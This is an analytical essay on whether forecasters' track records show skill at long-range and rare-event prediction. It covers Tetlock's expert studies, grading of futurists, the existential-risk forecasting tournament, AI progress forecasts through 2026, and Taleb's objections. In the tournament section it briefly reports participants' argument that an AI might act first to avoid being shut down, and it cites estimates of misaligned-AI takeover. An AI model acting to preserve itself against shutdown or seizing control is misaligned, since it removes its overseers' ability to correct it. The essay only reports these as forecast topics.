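The study's most important limit for the question of transfer is that Tetlock and colleagues classed people as experts by profession, not by a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The nearest thing to a test is that the group that was more accurate on nuclear weapons at 5 years was still more accurate at 25, and the two groups that were about as accurate as each other on borders at 5 years were still so at 25. The researchers take this as a sign that accuracy falls more slowly for people who start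 out more accurate.

The same people made forecasts for all three time horizons in one sitting, often based on one judgment. Someone who decided that Brazil would never build a bomb wrote 0% for each horizon and earned a perfect score on all three. That alone would make scores at different horizons agree, so even a strong correlation between each person's 5-year and 25-year scores would be weak evidence that skill carries over to longer horizons. Tetlock and colleagues do not report that correlation. A fair test would need people with track records on other questions, scored before the long-range forecasts began.

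### Why there is so little else to score

Old predictions exist, but evidence of how accurate they were is scarce. For his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He then commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent, but concluded that no one should draw major conclusions from it or from the earlier studies. One problem was that the new study graded every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, which led to odd verdicts in many cases.

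Many old forecasts were too vague to judge, like the 1964 one about "reliable" weather forecasts. Even precise ones can be hard to score if nobody kept the right figures. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the two available sources had no count for that year, so the graders had to estimate one.

Muehlhauser also found that the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Even the best-known long-range studies seem never to have been checked for accuracy by their own authors or funders. They rarely had several people answer the same questions, so no one can compare the forecasters, and they rarely included a simple baseline.

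An organizer can get around vague wording by naming judges in advance. Metaculus, for example, asked whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their low-energy nuclear reactors worked. It named two people to decide and three physicists to settle any disagreement, so forecasters had a precise event to predict, the judges' verdict. Muehlhauser warns that using judges can be very expensive. Forecasters also have to predict the judges' psychology, and over 25 years the judges may lose interest or die.

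Muehlhauser found two pieces of mildly encouraging evidence about longer horizons. In *Expert Political Judgment*, accuracy fell less between the short-term and long-term forecasts than he had assumed from the common summary that it declined toward chance by five years. An unpublished Good Judgment Project report on the second to fourth seasons measured how well people told events from non-events at different times before questions closed. At about 375 days, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better than chance and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline beyond a year, but says we can't know. Like the 300-day result, the 375-day figure can come only from unusually long questions.

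### Grading the futurists

Writers who predicted the future for a general audience left a much larger record, though they almost never gave probabilities. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, paid Arb to grade the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He was relying on similar long-range predictions about advanced AI and wanted to know whether such predictions were of any use. He picked the three because he remembered hearing the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction". They were famous for their stories, so he had not selected them for being right.

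Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and marked each technology-related prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
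|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky by correctly predicting in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on telephone screens. He also wrongly expected vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein did much worse. He contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

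To account for some predictions being easier than others, Arb's graders rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right on 10 of 21 and Clarke on 14 of 24, slightly better than their overall records. Harder predictions should come true less often, so the ratings probably measured difficulty poorly. The graders were guessing, decades later, what had been obvious in 1964.

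Different graders can also disagree about the same prediction. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer (2025) had o1, a language model now long out of date, find and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, using Arb's three categories. Of the ten predictions that both o1 and Arb identified, they gave seven the same verdict. Spicer considers Brier scores unsuitable for such predictions, which also lack the stated probabilities needed to calculate them.

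The software engineer Dan Luu was much stricter in a 2022 essay. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, read predictions as literally as he could, and counted near misses as misses. He judged 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions correct, 10% of the business writer Patrick Dixon's and 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited the same Kurzweil predictions to support a claim that 86% were correct. Luu refused to score writers such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt because he found most of their predictions too vague, and he left out anything Kaku said "may" happen, since that can't be wrong.

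That last rule explains part of the gap between Luu's figures and Arb's. Arb had marked as correct a passage saying that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu still thinks Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score much higher than the futurists he assessed under stricter rules.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how to count votes on Kurzweil's predictions. Volunteers had rated 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019 on a five-step scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that votes for "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered those for "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one, and calls Kurzweil's overall record between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that volunteers were free to skip predictions, so the vote totals are weak evidence of his accuracy. By Luu's count, only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounds to "true", while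 32 had an average that rounds to "false".

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000*, which Open Philanthropy (2017) describes as the product of five years of work at the Hudson Institute, lists 100 technologies to expect by that year. The researcher Richard Albright later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90% to 95% confidence. If so, Kahn and Wiener did very badly, since being right 45% of the time at 90% confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Karnofsky answers that overconfidence is a separate fault, and that getting nearly half of a list of interesting predictions right is still useful to someone who discounts the confidence.

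Luu also looked for people with better records. Most of those he found knew their subject deeply, such as Microsoft's leaders writing about the internet in the 1990s. He chose them from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets in a different way, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. That takes skill, but it also requires being free to decline questions, which a forecaster asked for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is not.

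Karnofsky argues that today's long-range forecasts about AI deserve more trust than the science fiction writers' casual guesses, because today's forecasters weigh evidence at length, state probabilities and practise calibration. Luu replies that these habits help only when the probabilities come from understanding the subject. He points to an elaborate model of when AI will transform the economy. Its probability for 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how much cheaper computing is assumed to become, and he thinks its author had little basis for choosing that assumption. The 1997 forecasts offer some support for both arguments. The nuclear experts probably had no calibration training and answered in a hurry on a crude scale, yet they beat well-educated generalists at 25 years because they knew more about the subject. The border experts also knew more about their subject than the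 generalists did, but this did not help them.

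## How did proven forecasters do on AI progress and existential risk?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, who had already shown that they were accurate at short range, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The nuclear and border forecasters of 1988 and 1997 and the futurists had not shown this before they made forecasts decades ahead. The institute asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions, some due to resolve by 2024 and others not until 2100. Enough of the early questions have now resolved to compare each group's accuracy with its views about the end of the century.

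### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) and 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Two analysts independently used people's publications and work history to judge who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, says that people refined their forecasts and wrote out their reasons in teams over four stages. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments, so participants had a reason to persuade each other as well as to be accurate.

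Forecasts about distant years like 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for questions about years after 2030 the institute used a proxy called reciprocal scoring. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who came closest to the others' actual answers scored highest. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well on this measure also tend to be accurate at short range, but nobody knows whether they are accurate at long range.

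### What each group predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The table shows their median forecasts for AI, where "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

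| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups placed nearly all of the risk of extinction by 2050 after 2030. The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 was 300 times their estimate for 2030, and the experts' was 55 times theirs. If the yearly risk were constant, the 2050 estimate would be only about three and a half times the 2030 one. The later estimates therefore depend heavily on when people think powerful AI will arrive.

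The teams argued about that timing and about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Doubters said that AI might need new breakthroughs, that the logistics would be extremely hard, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. Worried participants replied that progress had already been faster than predicted, that an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

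Estimates of such small risks can depend on the answer format. In the institute's survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the groups' estimates of extinction risk by 2100.

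The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extinction seriously, so their median forecast may differ from that of AI specialists in general.

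### Four months without agreement

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on each other's evidence. They suggest it makes more sense if people look for support for their existing beliefs once they no longer expect a bad score to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

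The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone who honestly thinks AI will be harmless until it becomes very powerful would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. That belief is a poorer explanation for misjudging other people's opinions.

The format may also have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, and feeling little connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted live calls to discuss disagreements in depth.

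People who estimated a higher risk from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from pandemics and nuclear war. So part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile civilization is in general, which evidence about AI alone would not settle.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the less worried forecasters. Among superforecasters, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.088% for the best-scoring fifth, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the best-scoring fifth, which was only five people, compared with 3% overall. Superforecasters also outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may just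 know each other's opinions well.

### The first 38 outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 SD, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

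This near-tie is for all 38 questions combined, not for each subject. It is still mild evidence that forecasting skill transfers, because the superforecasters had proved themselves mainly on geopolitics. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, though they probably put in much less effort.

But individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did worse than simple baselines that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

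The participants' median forecast was about 1 SD more accurate than individual forecasts. That gain is more than five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing which group's forecasts to use. There was only weak evidence that even the median beat a forecast of no change, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Both groups did badly on the AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

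| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some of the superforecasters' AI forecasts had failed even sooner. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their forecasts of the price of computing and the cost of the most expensive AI training run were already wrong when the institute first published its findings, and that the estimated price of computing lay outside their 90% interval. The superforecasters had also been more conservative about these quantities than Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose model estimates when the computing needed for transformative AI will become affordable.

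Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

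On all six of these questions, superforecasters expected slower technical progress than experts did, which made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI. Opposite strengths can offset each other in an average, so the two groups' nearly equal average scores on the full set do not mean they were equally good on each subject. With a different mix of questions, either group might have come out clearly ahead.

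### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one.

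This result does not show whether forecasting skill transfers to long horizons. Testing that would require comparing people's accuracy now with their accuracy about 2100, which nobody can measure yet. The institute instead compared their accuracy now with their estimates for 2100. Suppose the true risk is 1%, good forecasters all give answers close to 1%, and poor forecasters' answers scatter widely on both sides of it. The median answer would be 1% in both groups, so accuracy and estimates would be uncorrelated even though skill transfers perfectly. The correlation would also be near zero if the estimates reflected people's temperaments rather than skill.

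A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret. People who expect little to change will score well on questions about slow-moving quantities and will tend to give a low chance of extinction. If most of the resolved questions are about such quantities, low estimates of risk will go with high accuracy because both come from expecting little change. A set with more questions about AI would have rewarded people who expected rapid change, and they might have been more worried about extinction.

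We cannot choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates of AI risk based on the forecasters' accuracy so far. The groups scored about the same, and the most accurate individuals in the tournament gave much the same range of answers as the rest.

Good forecasting records outside the tournament don't settle the question either. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with a strong record in public competitions, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no catastrophe happened before sufficiently advanced AI existed. The XPT superforecasters gave 2.13% for a different event, AI causing the death of a tenth of humanity, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, that difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Samotsvety's estimate came from only 13 people, but they may have known more about AI than the superforecasters did.

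### AI forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from 2025 and 2026 with what had happened by October 2026. Todd sits on the panel, so he was grading some of his own forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

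The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with the outcomes. The figures come from Todd, Forecasting Research Institute results for April and May 2026, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
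| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability, in hours of expert work | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
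| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | 60% chance by 2040 (median expert) | Apparently September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to one |

Specialists also did poorly on the last item. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of that kind. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

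Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey answers with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close to the actual score of 66.3%, but later raised that score to 72.6%.

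Epoch AI's respondents were much closer on FrontierMath than the panel was. In August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The two groups forecast different years, but the comparison suggests that accuracy on AI depended a lot on who was asked and how closely they followed the field.

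Forecasters did not always underestimate AI. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

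### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people have shifted much earlier. In 2022, the XPT superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour at low cost, or to transform the economy to a similar degree, would exist by 2070. By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a midpoint of 2047, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2047. The definitions and some of the forecasters differ, but a change that large probably reflects a real shift in opinion.

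The wording of the panel's question also matters, because it asks for a prediction of the panel's verdict, which could come before or after AGI itself. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to correct its account of an earlier question of the same type.

Superforecasters have recently raised their expectations of AI more than experts have. The institute asked the same people in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks as 8 and agriculture as 9. The average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. Superforecasters were the more cautious group in 2022, but they now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

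Other groups with a record of forecasting AI have also brought their dates forward. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a similar change for the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after an outside estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was speeding up the research.

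A forecaster who expects to move a predicted date earlier next month has a reason to move it today, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster has been reacting too slowly to the evidence. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, which looks more like a response to news. The superforecasters and Sentinel only moved their dates earlier, but they made too few revisions to prove that they were slow to react.

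Moving a forecast date closer is not in itself evidence of accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years, but leaves open whether the researchers were learning from progress or following an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The superforecasters' forecast of 2047, made in 2026, falls inside that window. Sentinel's forecast of 2028 does not, and we will soon know whether it was right.

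### A general habit or a single surprise

One possible explanation for the superforecasters' poor results on AI is that their usual method fails when a trend speeds up. They start from base rates and expect most things to stay roughly as they are, which scores well on most geopolitical questions and worked well on hydrogen. Todd describes a version of this problem in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate, so he often guessed halfway between the two, but the faster rate continued.

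Todd also says that he misjudged the scale. Suppose a test score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. After another year and a half, it will reach 10% if it keeps gaining two points every six months, or 32% if it keeps doubling. Both forecasts continue the trend, so even a simple baseline depends on a judgment about what kind of trend it is.

The other reading is that the forecasters were surprised only once and we have counted that surprise several times. All four AI outcomes in the XPT depended on how quickly language models improved. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If the four were really one event, the better figure is the typical ratio for a single question, about 3 to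 1. That is a reason to listen to the experts more on AI progress, but many forecasters with excellent records have had one miss of that size.

The later forecasts favour the first reading for AI. After a single surprise, well-informed forecasters should adjust, and their next forecasts should miss in both directions. The panel's members made their 2025 forecasts after three years of unexpectedly fast progress, yet most of those scored so far were too low. This evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because all of these forecasts cover the same short period of rapid growth. It is also weaker because Epoch AI's respondents faced the same trend and came close on most of their questions.

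Neither reading justifies a general rule that superforecasters underestimate change. They overestimated progress in both climate technologies, so speeding up all their forecasts would have made the climate ones less accurate. AI is the only rapidly accelerating subject on which researchers have tested them this closely. Their record on AI is a good reason to doubt the slow timelines they gave in 2022, but a weaker reason to doubt their current ones, because they have revised them heavily.

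Correcting the timelines would close only part of the gap on extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The lower figures are the same respondents' tournament forecasts, which used a slightly different definition of extinction. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament and six times under the 2070 assumption. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was half of what the experts had given without it.

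The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The result will again show which group better judged the speed of AI progress. But most of the disagreement about extinction concerns what AGI would do once it existed, and none of the 38 questions scored so far tested that.

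## Can a track record show skill on rare or unprecedented events?

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. In many disagreements about catastrophes, both probabilities are small but one is several times the other. A long enough series of scored forecasts on similar events would show which kind of forecaster to believe, and we can roughly estimate the length needed with simple arithmetic.

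### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of several hundred dams will fail next year, with failures independent of one another. One says 0.1% for every dam and the other says 1%. If 1% is right, the first forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but her expected Brier score is worse by only the squared gap between her forecast and the true chance, which is (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008 per dam. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% has an expected loss of 0.01 on a single question, about as much as the first forecaster loses on 123 dams.

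*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) explains that only the size of the gap between the forecast and the true probability matters under Brier's rule. The rule therefore treats saying 0.1% instead of 1% the same as saying 50% instead of 50.9%, even though the first error could decide whether a town below a dam pays for repairs and the second hardly matters.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

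logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under this score, a perfect forecast gets 0 and every other forecast gets less than 0. As with the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The table shows what forecasters score if the event happens.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
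|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | −9.2 |

The Brier score can't go above 1, so if an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance scores barely worse than one who gave it 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without limit, by 2.3 points each time the forecast probability is ten times lower, and it is infinite for a forecast of 0%.

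The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true chance is 70%, one person says 79% and another says 60%. The first has the better expected Brier score, and the second has the better expected logarithmic score.

Logarithmic scores also have a useful interpretation. The difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one of them over the other. Each dam that fails favours the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1. Each dam that survives favours the 0.1% forecaster, but only by 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. If 1% is right, the average gain per question for the right forecaster is

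0.01 × ln(10) − 0.99 × ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0141

It can take hundreds of resolved questions to tell a forecaster who gives rare events a 1% chance from one who gives them 0.1%. If 1% is right, it takes about 213 questions on average for the results to favour the right forecaster by 20 to 1. If 0.1% is right, it takes about 445. Each figure is ln(20), about 3.0, divided by the average gain in log-likelihood per question, which is 0.014 in the first case and 0.0067 in the second.

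A single series of outcomes can easily mislead. If 213 dams each have a 1% chance of failing, there is about a 12% chance that none will fail, and the outcomes will then favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. They will favour the right one by at least 20 to 1 only if three or more dams fail, which happens about 36% of the time. The calculation assumes that the dams fail independently. If one flood could destroy several, it would take more dams to tell the forecasters apart.

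Forecasting tournaments have not collected the data needed to show skill on rare events. IARPA wanted questions that were neither too hard nor too easy, so it chose events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers 2022, *False Dichotomy Alert*). Forecasters sometimes went below 1% on these questions, for example when a deadline was days away and nothing had happened, but that is a different skill from judging the chance of something that has seldom or never happened. A superforecaster's record is therefore almost no evidence that she can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

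A single unprecedented event provides no series of outcomes to score. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio favours a person who said 0.1% over one who said 1% by only 1.009 to 1. The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war have the same problem, and if a war did reverse the scores, it would be too late to use the information.

### The chance of a disaster and its size

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, has a different objection. He thinks even a long and excellent record on yes-or-no questions would be a poor guide to danger, because such questions don't measure how bad an event is. If the question is whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people, two million deaths and two hundred million deaths both count as "yes".

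Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares the expected harm from all events beyond a threshold with a shortcut estimate, the probability of passing the threshold multiplied by the harm at the threshold. If the harm follows a bell curve, the shortcut works well for rare events, because an event that passes a very high threshold usually passes it only slightly. The shortcut fails for "fat-tailed" quantities, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total. The table shows how many times larger the true expected harm is than the shortcut's estimate.

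| Chance of passing the threshold | Bell curve | Fat-tailed example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.36 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.14 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.08 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 11 |

In the fat-tailed column, *α* is 1.1 and the ratio is *α* / (*α* − 1), where *α* describes how quickly the chance of an event falls as its size increases. The smaller *α* is, the more the extremes dominate. As *α* falls toward 1, the ratio grows without limit, and at 1 or below the expected harm is infinite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports an estimate below 1 for pandemic deaths. The world's population limits the death toll, so the expected number of deaths is finite, but it depends mostly on the largest pandemics, for which we have the least data.

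The probability and the harm can even move in opposite directions. Taleb gives the example of a skewed quantity whose average stays fixed while its uncertainty grows. By his formulas, when the uncertainty parameter doubles from 1 to 2, the chance of ending up above the average falls from 31% to 16%, but the expected payoff from outcomes above the average rises from 69% to 84% of the average. A forecaster could therefore be right to about halve her probability even though the expected payoff from those outcomes had risen.

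Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo call it a "masquerade" to assess extreme risks with forecasting tournaments. They recommend extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a distribution's far end. They point out that the Netherlands sets the height of its dykes by the most extreme sea levels it can expect, including ones that have never occurred. For risks that multiply and threaten everyone, such as a new epidemic, they would act early instead of waiting for a reliable forecast. They want evidence that something is harmless, not just a lack of evidence that it is harmful.

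Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments were designed to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities for events in the near future, not to estimate extremes. They see this work as complementary to preparing for extremes. Their argument uses signal detection theory, which describes the trade-off between catching real threats and raising false alarms. In their illustration, loosely based on Good Judgment Project results, superforecasters who catch half of all real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for regular forecasters who catch as many. Better forecasters improve the trade-off, while policymakers decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, and those worried about extremes will tolerate many.

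Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that deciding which precautions to take requires judging probabilities, even if nobody states them. Anyone can describe a way that a particle accelerator or a genetically modified crop might destroy the world. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some such claims are frivolous, but dismissing a claim as frivolous means judging it very improbable. Preparing for disasters is also expensive, so governments have to choose which ones to prepare for.

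The signal detection argument is weaker for rare events. Suppose the same rates applied to a threat that is real in one case in 1,000. Superforecasters would then raise about 320 false alarms for every real threat they caught, and regular forecasters about 620. Halving the false alarms is a real gain. But to decide whether to act on an alarm that is wrong 320 times out of 321, a government has to know how much harm acting would prevent, and yes-or-no forecasts leave that out. Those rates are also optimistic. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and say that neither side knows how quickly.

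Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the idea that the two approaches are complementary. They add that, for fat-tailed quantities, the size of event that has probability *p* of being exceeded is proportional to *p* raised to the power −1/*α*. If *α* is 0.5, the 1-in-1,000 event is 100 times as large as the 1-in-100 event. The Brier score barely distinguishes between those two probabilities, but planning for the rarer event could mean building 100 times as many hospital beds.

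Tetlock's side cites his joint paper with Taleb, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), as recognizing that the two approaches are complementary. Taleb says it argued the exact opposite, and that this was why he refused to take part in IARPA's tournament. In the abstract, Taleb and Tetlock wrote that yes-or-no bets capture real-world exposures poorly and that using them as protection can be disastrous. That fits Taleb's account better, although it doesn't rule out the other.

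Tetlock and his co-authors also challenged Taleb to disclose the results of his own investment strategy, which is meant to pay off in crashes. Taleb's side answered that a single track record can't support a general claim, especially since records in finance can hide exposure to extreme events. They noted that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. A good record can mislead in the same way when a forecaster has always said that disasters won't happen.

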